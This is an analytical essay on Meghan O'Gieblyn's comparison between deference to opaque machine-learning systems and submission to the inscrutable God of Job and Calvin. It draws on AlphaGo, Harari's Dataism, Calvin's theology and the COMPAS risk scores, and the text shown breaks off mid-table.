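# Meghan O'Gieblyn on opaque algorithms, Dataism and the inscrutable God

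## What does Meghan O'Gieblyn say about opaque algorithms, and where does the argument come from?

Meghan O'Gieblyn is an American essayist who writes about religion and technology. Since 2019 she has argued that people who rely on a computer system nobody can explain, because they believe it knows more than they do, put themselves in the position of a believer before a God whose reasons humans cannot know. She is writing about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out their own methods from examples. Her argument concerns human trust, and she does not claim that any machine is divine. She had left Christianity before she made the argument.

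O'Gieblyn grew up in an evangelical family and at 18 went to Moody Bible Institute in Chicago to study theology, intending to enter full-time ministry. She dropped out after two years and soon began calling herself agnostic, as she recalls in Nautilus' *Consciousness, Creativity, and Godlike AI*. A couple of years later she read the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became absorbed in transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. She noticed only much later how closely its promises of perfected bodies, resurrection and an end to death followed what she had believed as a Christian. She has written for magazines including Harper's and The New Yorker, and wrote Wired's advice column, "Cloud Support". Her first book, the essay collection *Interior States*, won the 2018 Believer Book Award. Her newest, *Will and Attention*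 (Penguin Random House, 2026), is a memoir about religion, addiction and the difficulty of lasting personal change.

The texts that matter for the argument about algorithms are these:

- "Good Shepherds", an essay that The Believer published in 2019 and the most compact version.
- *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), a book in seven sections, one of them called "Algorithm".
- Interviews from 2021 onwards, in which she restates the argument more plainly and, in places, revises it.

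### How a black box comes about

A neural network, the kind of program at issue, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a network that detects card fraud, the inputs might be numbers for the amount, hour and place of a payment. Each node in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The last layer produces a single number, which the engineers read as the probability of fraud.

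The weights start out random, and the answers are worthless. To train the network, engineers give it a payment whose true status they already know and measure how far off its answer is. They then calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjust all the weights accordingly. After a great many rounds, the answers become good.

Engineers can print out every weight in the network and check every multiplication, but they can't translate them into reasons. Nobody wrote a rule such as "be suspicious of large purchases abroad at three in the morning", and if the finished network contains something equivalent, it is probably spread over a huge number of weights, each of which also contributes to other answers. Engineers also can't tell from a good score on familiar examples which pattern produced it. Teachers of machine learning illustrate this with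 a story, probably invented, about a network that the US Army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well on the army's photographs but no better than chance in the field. The tanks had been photographed on a clear morning and the empty forest on a cloudy afternoon, so the network had learned to tell sun from cloud.

A system of this sort is a black box because the people who rely on it can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the steps between. The term covers more than one situation. The Frailest Thing's *Resisting the Habits of the Algorithmic Mind*, a post on a technology blog, gives the case of someone whom a program has turned down for a loan or a job. The reason may be hidden from that person only because the company keeps its formula secret, and disclosure would fix that. O'Gieblyn makes a stronger claim in *Good Shepherds*. The data are so vast and the resulting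 models so complex, she writes, that "no one, including their creators, can decipher how they reach conclusions". She treats this as a trade-off for accuracy.

She described the chatbots that arrived after her essay in the same way. In a 2023 podcast interview, No Small Endeavor's *Are robots going to destroy humanity?*, she points out that engineers trained ChatGPT to predict the next word and found that it had also learned to program and translate. She told Nautilus that making such models was "a kind of alchemy".

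### AlphaGo's move 37

O'Gieblyn opens the essay in Seoul in March 2016, where Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles in the board game Go, played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. Midway through, the program made a move so odd that people in the room took it for a mistake. A former champion called it "not a human move". "Even AlphaGo's creator could not explain the algorithm's choice," she writes, and the move proved decisive. She apparently returned to the example in her 2021 book, since a review excerpted in the American Go E-Journal mentions it.

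The way AlphaGo chose the move can be explained in outline. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible board positions, so no computer can try them all. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the program chose moves without doing so. One neural network, the "policy network", selects moves, and another, the "value network", predicts who will win from a given position. The engineers first trained the program on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself and strengthened whatever led to wins. During a match, a search procedure followed up the promising moves and picked the one with the best prospects. So O'Gieblyn's remark that AlphaGo "programmed itself" goes too far. People designed the networks, the search and the training, although they did not write down how to play well.

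The odd move was the 37th of the second game. Google said just after the match that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. The program itself had made that estimate, based on what it had learned from human games, and David Silver, the lead researcher, could look it up afterwards. DeepMind could therefore say a fair amount about the move. The program had rated it as one a professional would almost never make, and had chosen it because the self-play training and the search pointed to a win.

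Nobody could get from AlphaGo the kind of reason a Go teacher gives, which would explain what the stone was doing there and why it was worth more than the obvious alternatives. The value network outputs only an estimate of the chance of winning. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, offers something closer to a reason in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), where he says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. He calls this foresight, but it is also hindsight, because the program could have produced a high estimate without having calculated that later position. Silver told MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised "us, its makers". Being surprised by a move is weaker than being unable to explain it, and O'Gieblyn's sentence conflates the two. Her sentence holds for why the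 move was good Go, but much less for how the program came to pick it.

Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. He had therefore matched move 37 within days, by the same measure that made it seem inhuman. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

What Go players did next fits her argument better than the move does. By October 2017 professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's openings in tournaments, even though Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that no one fully understood how some of them led to victory. This is deference, which means accepting a system's answer because of its record or supposed superiority, without seeing reasons for it. But the players were also experimenting, and the borrowed moves were not yet bringing them consistent wins. They could test the moves because every game of Go ends with a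 winner. A parole board that keeps a prisoner inside on a program's advice can't test that advice in the same way, because it never learns what he would have done if released.

### The argument step by step

O'Gieblyn is an essayist and does not number her premises. This report puts them in order below and draws on the interviews where the essay is brief.

1. **The systems predict well.** Her examples in 2019 include cancer, financial fraud and faces in photographs. On the podcast she adds Google's translation program, whose chief boasted that nobody on his team knew Chinese; they had simply fed it masses of matching English and Mandarin documents.

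2. **Nobody can give their reasons.** She knows that engineers have methods for working backwards from a decision to the data that may have triggered it. In the essay she calls the results intelligent guesses at best, and cites a former software engineer, Sam Ritchie, who prefers the word "narratives".

3. **Defenders answer that the machine takes in more than we do.** In On the Media's *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, a radio interview, she sums up the common defence: the systems are more intelligent than people and have far more data, so they can understand the world in a way people cannot. Her favourite specimen is "The End of Theory", a 2008 article by Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, who held that with enough data the search for causes becomes unnecessary. Edwards (2021), in *All the Eternal Questions*, a review of her book, quotes her paraphrase of the moral: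 people should perhaps "trust the wisdom of algorithms".

4. **Believers were told the same about God.** When she objected at Bible school that a doctrine seemed unethical, professors told her that God's ways are higher than ours. The Book of Job and the theology of John Calvin stand behind that reply.

5. **So the user's part becomes submission.** People's role, in the essay's words, is "not to question the algorithmic logic but to submit to it".

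Jag Bhalla criticized the first step of the argument in *Why Data Isn't Divine*, his 2021 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. He complained that O'Gieblyn was too respectful of the industry's promises, especially in medicine, and cited a study in The BMJ in which 34 of 36 AI programs for breast-cancer screening were less accurate than a single radiologist. His criticism was fair at the time, but by 2026 the general premise hardly needs defending. Hassabis reports that more than three million researchers use DeepMind's database of predicted protein structures, and that a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

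By 2023 O'Gieblyn had moved slightly closer to Bhalla's view. She told No Small Endeavor that people had become more aware of how often the systems are wrong, and that she suspected the errors were built into the technology. This weakens her argument less than it may seem to, because people need only *believe* that the system knows better in order to submit to it. She thinks biased decisions are more dangerous when they come from a machine, which gives them a "veneer of objectivity".

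Step three matters most to the argument, and it contains two different defences of deferring to the system. One is that the system has a good record, which people can check and which a bad record would refute. The other is that the system understands what human beings cannot. This defence is immune to objections, because a decision that looks wrong only shows how little the objector understands. The second defence resembles what O'Gieblyn's professors told her. Anderson's article fits it less neatly than she suggests. His model was Google's early search engine, which ranked pages by counting links. He was giving up on explaining the world, but Google's engineers fully understood how the search engine worked.

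In step five, the line about submission directly follows a passage about "Dataism", the historian Yuval Noah Harari's name for a creed that gives authority to whatever processes data best. The line describes what such a creed would require of people. How people actually behave around these systems is a separate, empirical question.

### An epistemological danger

Early in the essay, O'Gieblyn dismisses the warnings of Elon Musk and Bill Gates about runaway machines. She writes that the smartest critics see that the immediate threat is "not existential but epistemological". That is, it concerns how people acquire knowledge and what they accept as knowledge, rather than human survival.

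A correct diagnosis from a black box helps the patient, but the doctor cannot say what it rests on, tell whether this patient is the exception, or teach a student anything except to consult the machine again. If this habit spread across medicine, courts and banks, society would have plenty of right answers but fewer people able to argue about them. On the podcast, O'Gieblyn described this as almost a return to a "pre-Enlightenment epistemology", in which people looked to the stars or to oracles, and added that she was not the first to say so. She also mentioned oracles in *An Interview with Wired's Spiritual Advisor Meghan O'Gieblyn*. When Wenger asked what users and builders of AI should be thinking about, she wondered whether people want tools or "some kind of oracle". She told Publishers Weekly in 2021 that the hope for oracles already extended to moral decisions.

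O'Gieblyn has since softened her contrast with existential risk. The podcast interview took place in the week that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She took the statement seriously and traced the alarm to very powerful, very opaque technologies whose abilities even their builders have trouble anticipating. On that view, existential risk has the same source as the danger she had contrasted it with.

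### Where the comparison came from

O'Gieblyn acknowledges that others compared algorithms to God before she did. She told No Small Endeavor that her book grew out of noticing how many religious metaphors were creeping into writing about technology, and that calling black-box algorithms god-like or divine "was happening a lot around 2016, 2017". She told On the Media that several critics had already brought up Job. Ian Bogost had earlier invited readers of The Atlantic to replace the word "algorithm" with "God" and see whether the meaning changed, an exercise discussed in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*.

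O'Gieblyn complained to Publishers Weekly that technology criticism kept to the immediate economic and political consequences and had forgotten much older debates on the same questions. She had sat through some of those debates as a student and been told that human reason is too small to judge. In The Millions' *Through the Human Lens* (2021), she responded to the same answer, now applied to computers. She doubted that people need ever more sophisticated machines to comprehend the world for them, and thought they would have to find a way to understand it on their own terms.

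## Why does she compare algorithms to the God of Job and Calvin?

Defences of opaque algorithms reminded O'Gieblyn of the reasoning she had met at Bible school, where her teachers expected her to accept God's verdicts without understanding them, which she found she couldn't do. This God refuses to tell Job why he is suffering, and in the theology of John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, he decides before people are born which of them he will save. Chicago Review of Books' *Blurred Lines in “God, Human, Animal, Machine”* (2021) quotes her book's name for him, a "boundless alien deity".

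### Job asks why

Job, in the Hebrew Bible, is a rich and upright man who loses his livestock, his children and his health. In "Good Shepherds", O'Gieblyn tells his story as a court case in which Job, as prosecuting attorney, demands that God explain his suffering. God appears, but only to overwhelm him with questions that no human could answer, beginning with "Where were you when I laid the foundation of the earth?" Job backs down and admits that he spoke of things he did not understand. In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, a rebroadcast of a 2021 radio interview, she puts God's reply in plainer words: "Your human mind is too small." God sees the world at a scale that Job can't glimpse, and defenders of opaque algorithms make nearly the same claim about these systems.

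Job never learns why he suffers, but readers of the biblical book find out in the opening scene. God holds Job up as a model of integrity, and a figure called the Satan asks whether Job is good only because God rewards him. Davis (2001), in *The Sufferer's Wisdom*, explains that "the Satan" is a title, something like chief prosecutor in the heavenly court, and not the devil of later tradition. God accepts what The Gospel Coalition's *Job Mystery and Faith* calls a wager, and lets the Satan take everything from Job to see whether Job will curse God.

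Anyone can understand the wager behind Job's suffering, so Job is more like a loan applicant whose bank keeps its formula secret than a person facing a system nobody can decipher. God talks from the whirlwind about the size of creation and never mentions the wager. Job concludes that the answer is beyond him, but God may have withheld it. A believer can reply that the wager isn't God's whole reason, since the book doesn't explain why he agreed to it. Still, a company that wants to protect its formula could talk about complexity and leave its customers thinking, as Job did, that the answer is beyond them.

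The ending of Job makes it hard to read the book as a lesson in submission. Job's three friends spend much of the book insisting that God is just, so Job must have deserved his losses. The Millions' *Judging God* reads their speeches as showing that the traditional ways of justifying God fail. God seems to agree. He tells the friends in Job 42:7, quoted in a sermon called *The Trial of God*, that they "have not spoken of me what is right, as my servant Job has". Some interpreters think this praise covers only Job's last words, in which he backs down, and the verse doesn't settle the matter. But if it also covers his complaints, God prefers Job's demand for reasons to the friends' defense of his punishment.

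That would spoil O'Gieblyn's use of Job as an example of submission, but it would help her argument. Job's friends infer from his suffering that he must be guilty. Someone who assumes that an applicant is a bad risk because the model turned him down reasons the same way.

### What her teachers told her

O'Gieblyn was at Bible school in the early 2000s, when New Calvinism, a revival of Calvin's theology, was sweeping American evangelicalism. Several of her professors were drawn to it. Its central doctrine was predestination, the belief that God decided before people were born who would be saved. *Calvin's questions* (The Immanent Frame, 2016) describes the strict form, double predestination, in which God chooses a few people to save and actively damns everyone else, for reasons only he can know.

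Her moral objection, she told the radio programme, was that people were going to suffer in hell for eternity "when they didn't even have a choice in accepting or rejecting the gospel". The professors replied that God's ways are higher than ours, which left her question unanswered and also undermined her objection. As a child she had believed that her conscience reflected a moral order in the universe, she told The Millions, but the theologians she was now reading based morality solely on God's sovereign will. If they were right, her feeling that the doctrine was cruel was no evidence against it.

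Calvin's own text supports much of what she remembers. In *John Calvin's Institutes Of The Christian Religion, Book 3*, he admits that God's decree is "dreadful". He says that when people ask why God did something, the answer is "Because he pleased", and that anyone who asks *why* he pleased is looking for something higher than God's will, when there is no such thing. Calvin had already connected the two sources O'Gieblyn draws on, since he sends objectors to the Book of Job to learn about God's "incomprehensible wisdom and dreadful power".

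### Her history of the idea

O'Gieblyn also traces this idea of God to the fourteenth century. The God of her Sunday school was more like that of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, "an entity that could be rationally understood", and the world was orderly too. According to her essay, Christians held that view throughout the Middle Ages. Then, in the fourteenth century, theologians began to argue that rational laws did not bind God. He could command whatever he wanted, and his command made it good. She calls this doctrine nominalism and thinks it reached its height with the Reformers. She quotes Martin Luther, who began the Reformation, as saying that divine justice is "entirely alien to ourselves".

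Strictly speaking, "nominalism" is the wrong word. Nominalism is the view that only individual things exist, so there are horses but no universal "horseness" that they share. O'Gieblyn is describing voluntarism, the view that what is good or just depends on God's will and not on a standard that reason could discover. A person can hold either view without the other. An atheist can be a nominalist, and John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, believed that things really do share common natures but thought God could suspend the commandments against killing and theft. Popular histories conflate the two views partly because William of Ockham, the best-known nominalist, also gave God's will a very large role in ethics.

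Her dating has scholarly support. Michael Gillespie, in *The Theological Origins of Modernity*, traces the modern world to an almost complete victory of nominalism over scholasticism, the philosophy of the medieval universities. *Decline of Scholasticism* also puts the change in the early fourteenth century, but it describes the earlier harmony between faith and reason as only "comparative" and as having lasted about a century, rather than "throughout the Middle Ages".

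Other scholars see more continuity. Adams (2011), in *Powers Versus Laws*, argues that Aquinas, Scotus and Ockham all followed Aristotle in explaining the regular behaviour of natural things by something internal to them. Nature was therefore no less orderly for Ockham than for Aquinas, though this doesn't establish whether the same is true of his ethics. Aquinas also didn't think reason could get very far by itself. *Ockham on Faith and Reason* describes it as central Catholic doctrine that human reason is severely limited and further damaged by sin.

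I think the most damaging evidence is in Calvin's footnotes, so to speak.

He bases the rule that nobody may ask why God willed something on Augustine, who wrote some nine hundred years before Ockham, and on Paul's letter to the Romans, in which a clay pot has no right to question the potter. O'Gieblyn's chief example of the inscrutable God comes from an even older text, the Hebrew Bible's Book of Job, so the idea can't be a late medieval invention.

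All this damages only her history. Her argument depends on her professors having reasoned in a certain way and defenders of algorithms reasoning like them now, not on what happened in the fourteenth century. But she can no longer suggest that people started reasoning this way fairly recently.

### Is Calvin's God lawless?

O'Gieblyn told The Millions that God's justice, as she met it in her courses, was far beyond human understanding "and perhaps even arbitrary". Calvin agreed that it was beyond human understanding but denied that it was arbitrary. In the section where he calls God's will "the supreme rule of righteousness", he adds, "We do not imagine God to be lawless." He says that God is a law to himself and that his will is free from all vice. Calvin is rejecting the idea of God's "absolute power". In John Allen's translation, *Institutes of the Christian Religion (Vol. 2 of 2)*, he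 blames this idea on "the Romish theologians" and says it deserves detestation. So he thought he was opposing the late medieval doctrine that O'Gieblyn portrays him as completing.

Calvin made the same argument in the 159 sermons on Job that he preached in Geneva in 1554 and 1555. According to Dallas Theological Seminary's *Calvin's Teaching on Job*, he kept returning to God's incomprehensibility while maintaining that God is just. In the English edition of 1574, *Sermons of Master Iohn Caluin, vpon the booke of Iob*, he says that God uses no "lawless power" separate from his rightfulness. He also criticises someone, apparently Job, for "surmising that God uses an absolute or lawless power". Calvin concluded that Job argued a good case badly, while his friends argued a bad case well. In *Calvin's “Theodicy” in his Sermons on Job and the Hiddenness of God*, de Petris (2008) complains that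 scholars have largely ignored or denied Calvin's attempt to justify God.

Calvin's statements are hard to reconcile. If an act is righteous "by the mere fact of his willing it", calling God righteous seems to add nothing. Calvin answers that God by nature loves justice and hates injustice, so he could never will anything unjust. But a person God has condemned can't tell this God from an arbitrary one, because Calvin also denies that God owes anyone an account or that human beings are fit to judge. If O'Gieblyn means that Calvin's God has no standard, she is wrong about his doctrine, but she is right about what he expects of believers.

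The correction exposes a gap in her comparison. Calvin's believer submits because he trusts that the judge is good. Luther, in *The Bondage of the Will* (1525), adds that believers will see the justice of God's decisions in the life to come. A bank's customer has neither assurance. At best the bank can show him that the model is usually accurate, but an accurate model may still treat him unfairly. Someone who defers to an opaque algorithm as if to God submits without the belief that made submission reasonable, which makes O'Gieblyn's warning more pressing.

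### Ivan Karamazov's refusal

O'Gieblyn considers the possibility that a higher justice exists and that people would approve of it if they could see it. She finds her answer in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, a novel she had already discussed in 0s&1s' *Influenced XV* (2017), two years before the essay. The relevant chapter is "Rebellion". According to The Hedgehog Review (2023), it is one of two chapters in which many readers find the most powerful case against God.

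Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about a landowner who set his hounds on a small serf boy in front of his mother because the boy had hurt a dog's paw. Ivan grants that at the end of time everyone, including the mother, may understand how the boy's death belonged to a perfect harmony. He refuses the harmony anyway, because he thinks it cannot justify a child's suffering. He says he would rather keep his indignation, "even if I were wrong".

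O'Gieblyn's classmates thought the point of the scene was Alyosha's loving faith. She writes in her book that she "deeply admired Ivan in his rebellion", as she had admired Job in his. California Review of Books' *God, Human, Animal, Machine* also describes her as siding with Ivan. He gave her a way to object without first proving the higher logic false. She also came to think that in leaving the faith she had rejected "a system of human thought" rather than God. The claim that God's ways were higher had come from her professors, just as the claim that an algorithm knows best comes from people.

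Ivan's stance applies to some decisions better than others. He objects to harming a child for a larger good, and a defendant can object in the same spirit to a sentence that supposedly serves public safety. But whether a tumour is malignant is a question of fact, so a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis because she can't follow the reasoning isn't rebelling against injustice. Her refusal also harms the patient, while Ivan's protest harms nobody except perhaps himself.

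O'Gieblyn has since become less sympathetic to Ivan. In a 2024 book review for The New York Review of Books, she says she remembers his phrase about the "infinitely small Euclidean mind of man" when she reads about AI systems that their makers can't understand. Ivan's example of something beyond human understanding is a space in which parallel lines meet. She notes that he goes mad by the end of the novel, and calls it a "persistent human error" to keep trying to understand what our minds are not built for. This is uncomfortably close to what her professors said. The example also weakens her argument, because mathematicians had been reasoning about non-Euclidean geometry for decades when Dostoevsky wrote, and physicists now use it routinely. People can calculate with such a space and check the results even though nobody can picture it.

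### The comparison part by part

Cleveland Review of Books' *Observer Effect* sums up the analogy as predestination by "the Machine" in place of Calvin's God. Set out in detail, it looks like this:

| | Calvin's God | A black-box system that scores people |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | God alone, before anyone is born | An institution, using a model that people built |
| On what grounds | His own will | Data about the person and about similar people |
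| Who may ask why | Nobody; the question is impious | Anyone, but perhaps nobody can give a full answer |
| What the person judged can do | Nothing that changes the decree | Correct the data, appeal, or go elsewhere, where the institution and the law allow it |

The comparison is weakest on the question of who decides. In *AI Book Club recording of God, Human, Animal, Machine* (Johnson, 2026), one member of a reading group said he was sceptical of it because large companies make these systems for money. A lender chooses which model to buy, what it should predict and how high a score an applicant needs. Calvin could ask his opponents what they imagined God owed to man, but a lender does owe its applicants something. If it describes the model as a superior intelligence, they may forget that the lender is the one to ask.

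The most serious objection to her argument concerns the grounds of the decision. Calvin denied that God chooses people for merits he foresees in them. Medieval theologians said that God dooms the wicked because he foresees their depravity. Calvin thought they had this backwards, and that God foresees what will happen "simply because he has decreed" it. A predictive score is an attempt at foresight. A lender's model might use the records of earlier borrowers to estimate, from a man's income, debts and missed payments, how likely he is to default. If such a score resembles any doctrine of election, it is the one Calvin rejected, except that God's foreknowledge can't be mistaken.

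One similarity is that a score can count against a man what other people in his neighbourhood did, much as Calvin held that all human beings stand condemned through Adam's sin before they have done anything themselves. But everyone shares in Adam's sin, so it can't explain why God saves one person and passes over another, whereas the neighbours' record can be the reason two applicants are treated differently.

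Someone whom Calvin's God has passed over can therefore complain that nothing he did made any difference, while a rejected borrower is more likely to complain that the wrong things did. O'Gieblyn makes the second complaint herself when she tells No Small Endeavor that court algorithms absorbed biographical data that "shouldn't be part of the decision". Anyone who complains this way assumes that a decision has proper grounds and that people can argue about them, which Calvin would never have allowed in the case of election. Job suits her argument better than predestination does because he believes that there are standards, that he has met them, and that somebody owes him an explanation.

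Voluntarism also fits predictive systems badly. If God's will makes an act right, God can't be wrong about it. But a fraud detector that flags an honest payment has made a mistake, however intelligent its owners think it is.

The comparison is stronger when people ask for reasons. Calvin's objector and the rejected borrower may both be left without a reason they can understand or dispute. But Calvin rules out any answer beyond God's will, whereas engineers might one day find out what a model's decision was based on.

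O'Gieblyn told the podcast that the technologies are not inevitable, and that people have yet to decide "whether we're willing to use them at all". Nobody has that choice about Calvin's God, and a single borrower may not have it about a lending model either if every lender in town uses the same one.

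## What does she take from Harari's Dataism, and what does she fear losing?

The bluntest comparison between algorithms and the Christian God in O'Gieblyn's essay comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He writes in *Homo Deus* (2016) that just as Christians hold that people can't understand God and his plan, Dataism "declares that the human brain cannot fathom the new master algorithms". She quotes the line again in her book and says he makes "virtually the same analogy", according to the extracts in MindBlog's *The Data Deluge* (2023).

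### From God to feelings to algorithms

Harari presents Dataism as the latest change in where people look for authority. In a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he gives the example of choosing a book. Medieval people asked a priest or a rabbi, who told them to read the Bible. Under humanism, the worldview of the last two or three centuries, people went to a bookshop and followed their own taste, just as they voted according to their feelings. Now Amazon recommends books based on what the customer and millions of similar customers have liked. A Kindle can already record where readers slow down or give up. With sensors on the body, Harari suggests, Amazon could learn how each sentence of *War and Peace* affected a reader's blood pressure, and use that to advise her on whom to date or vote for.

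An algorithm's advice would only have to be better than the average person's own decisions, which Harari considers a low bar. He thinks experience leads people to hand over authority. For example, a driver who ignores Google Maps and gets stuck in traffic follows its directions the next time.

In *Homo Deus*, Dataism also holds that everything consists of flows of data, and that a thing's value depends on "its contribution to data processing", in the definition quoted by the study-guide site LitCharts. The abstract of *The Rise of Data Religion*, a 2016 University of Cambridge lecture, adds that humanity's "cosmic vocation" is to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and merge into it.

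A program that predicts whom someone would be happy with is still humanist, because the standard is her happiness, which the program is supposed to measure better than she can. Calvin's God doesn't base his decisions on anyone's happiness. O'Gieblyn's comparison therefore fits the version of Dataism that is a theory of the universe, which puts something above human feelings, much better than it fits Amazon's recommendations. It also fits a lending model, which serves the lender's purposes and not the applicant's.

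### What Harari thinks of the creed

The word is older than Harari's book. In a New York Times column of February 2013, David Brooks called "data-ism" the rising philosophy of the day. He meant a set of cultural assumptions, such as that "everything that can be measured should be measured". He was sceptical of them, though he credited data with correcting bad intuitions. Many teachers believe that pupils learn better when lessons match their learning styles, and Brooks reported that there was no evidence for this. He valued data as an aid to human judgement, but Harari's Dataists want it to replace that judgement.

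Harari didn't endorse Dataism. "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good," he said in Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, an interview about the book. He thought there was a good chance that the algorithms' supreme authority would be "just a myth" that people would accept anyway. He told the Carnegie audience that he was describing possibilities, "not forecasts". He showed them a satellite picture of Korea at night, with the South lit up and the North dark, to illustrate that people choose what to do with a technology. But he didn't clearly condemn Dataism either. When Noema's interviewer suggested that its success would destroy human autonomy and dignity, he called that "an open question".

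O'Gieblyn is less careful. She writes that Dataism "is already succeeding humanism as a ruling ideology", in a passage of her book that Chicago Review of Books quotes.

Harari has since become much more alarmed. Konch (2025), in *Review of “Nexus”*, points out that his book *Nexus* (2024) challenges the assumption that more information makes people wiser. Dataism can hardly do without that assumption. Kirkus Reviews' *Nexus* quotes him as writing that "most information is not an attempt to represent reality". In 2026 he told El País that AI could be a "great manipulative psychopath" (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). In September El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported his view that humanity might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. A month later, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that fascism isn't the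 worst case because "fascism is still human".

Unlike an oracle, which people choose to consult, a manipulator influences them whether they ask or not. O'Gieblyn's argument about submission fits the one Harari makes in *Homo Deus*.

### The particular God she adds

Harari's sentence refers only to "God and His plan". O'Gieblyn identifies this God as the one whose reasons humans cannot know. Her theory of why he keeps returning comes from the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), he argued that modern thinkers inherited questions from medieval theology and kept trying to answer them after forgetting where they came from. One such question arose when theologians began to doubt that God had made the world for human benefit. If he hadn't, people had no guarantee that their minds were suited to understanding it.

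In her book, O'Gieblyn follows this doubt through Descartes and Kant to current arguments about quantum physics and consciousness. She thinks people hoped technology would help them get past the limits of their own reason and reconnect them with the truth. But people can't understand how the machines they built reach their outputs either, so the new deity resembles "the one who got us into this problem in the first place".

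The story is elegant, but it's a weak explanation. Engineers adopted neural networks because they worked, and the networks' opacity was a side effect. Blumenberg is more useful for explaining why people *describe* opaque machines as they do.

O'Gieblyn and Harari also disagree about whom algorithms harm. Harari told Noema that the fight against discrimination by race or sex partly belonged to the past. He expected algorithms to turn people down "because you are you", which would leave each victim isolated, rather like Job, with no fellow sufferers to organise with. O'Gieblyn puts more weight on old prejudices that survive in the data, and her argument is stronger. A model that learns from past cases can score a new applicant only by what he has in common with other people, so he will usually have fellow sufferers, although he may have trouble finding them.

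### Does anyone still need a theory?

Her case about understanding begins with *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), an article she treats as a Dataist manifesto, although it never uses the word. Anderson argued that scientists used to need a model of how things work because they had too little data to tell a real connection from a coincidence without one. With enough data, he wrote, "Correlation is enough".

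Anderson's best example undermines his argument. The biologist Craig Venter sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air, and discovered thousands of species of bacteria and other life-forms without knowing what they looked like or how they lived. For each species, he had only what Anderson calls a "statistical blip", a sequence unlike any other in the database. But recognizing the blip as a new species requires a theory of what DNA is and how it differs between species.

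Correlation is also not enough when people act on a prediction. Suppose a hospital's records show that pneumonia patients with asthma rarely die, perhaps because doctors rush them into intensive care. A program trained on those records would correctly rate these patients as low-risk, but if the hospital therefore sent them home, some would die without that care.

O'Gieblyn's main objection is that people would stop trying to understand the world, and she would object even if Anderson were right about the predictions. Her book quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's reply to Anderson: "The point of a scientific theory is not that an angel will appreciate it." Its purpose, Lanier wrote, is human comprehension. This concern explains her 2023 remark to No Small Endeavor about a return to "pre-Enlightenment epistemology". Asked whether Dataism threatens humanity, she said it certainly threatens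 the idea, as old as the Renaissance or the Enlightenment, that people need to understand things for themselves.

The remark is half right. Harari's driver trusts Google Maps because he tested it against his own judgement and it did better, which is not a pre-Enlightenment reason for trust. Astrologers have no such record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. It would be new to stop looking for such explanations.

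### A proof that needs no faith

Mathematics is a cleaner test case than medicine. If an AI system produced a proof of a new theorem about prime numbers that was too long for any mathematician to follow, mathematicians would seem to be in the same position as the bank's customer, with an answer but no reasons.

But they don't have to take the system's word for it, because a much simpler program can check the proof. Checking of this kind works as follows:

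1. The theorem, and every definition it depends on, goes into a formal language that leaves no room for interpretation.
2. The proof becomes a long series of steps. Each must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules. From "a is less than b" and "b is less than c", for example, the next step may conclude that a is less than c.
3. A comparatively small program goes through the steps and rejects the proof if a single one fails.

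The checker would give the same result if a child or a random-number generator had written the proof, so the AI system's intelligence and track record don't matter. People still have to trust the checker, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and they can write a second one independently. People also have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If somebody had defined "prime" wrongly, the checker would accept a proof of something else.

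So a mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. In O'Gieblyn's argument, certainty and understanding go together, so people who can't follow the reasoning must either reject the answer or submit to it. But they can also accept an answer because its proof has been checked. Anyone who wants to understand the proof can still read its steps, although there may be a great many.

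Lanier's point still holds, since a theorem that nobody understands would disappoint most mathematicians, but they would have no reason to describe accepting it as faith.

### Questions without a checker

O'Gieblyn cares more about who decides what is just than about theorems. In her book, she writes that people have a duty "to define for ourselves what constitutes justice, and morality, and quality of life", and that they abandon that duty when they forget that meaning is a human category that numbers can't capture.

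O'Gieblyn draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Archimedes supposedly said that he could move the earth if he had somewhere outside it to stand, and Arendt used "the Archimedean point" for the distant view of humanity that modern science strives for. From far enough away, Arendt wrote, human activities look like "overt behavior", to be studied as psychologists study rats, and cars look as much a part of people as shells are of snails. O'Gieblyn infers that nobody looking from there can see choices, so inventions seem to evolve by themselves. She told No Small Endeavor that the ability to take this view is a "great gift", but that people who take it too far lose the point of view from which anything matters to them. She thinks people who hope that a machine with enough data will discover a universal ethics are hoping to reach the Archimedean point.

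One of her own examples shows why more data wouldn't help. ProPublica, a news organisation, found in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both. Both can be true, as these invented figures show:

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
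|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 500, of whom 400 reoffend | 200, of whom 160 reoffend |
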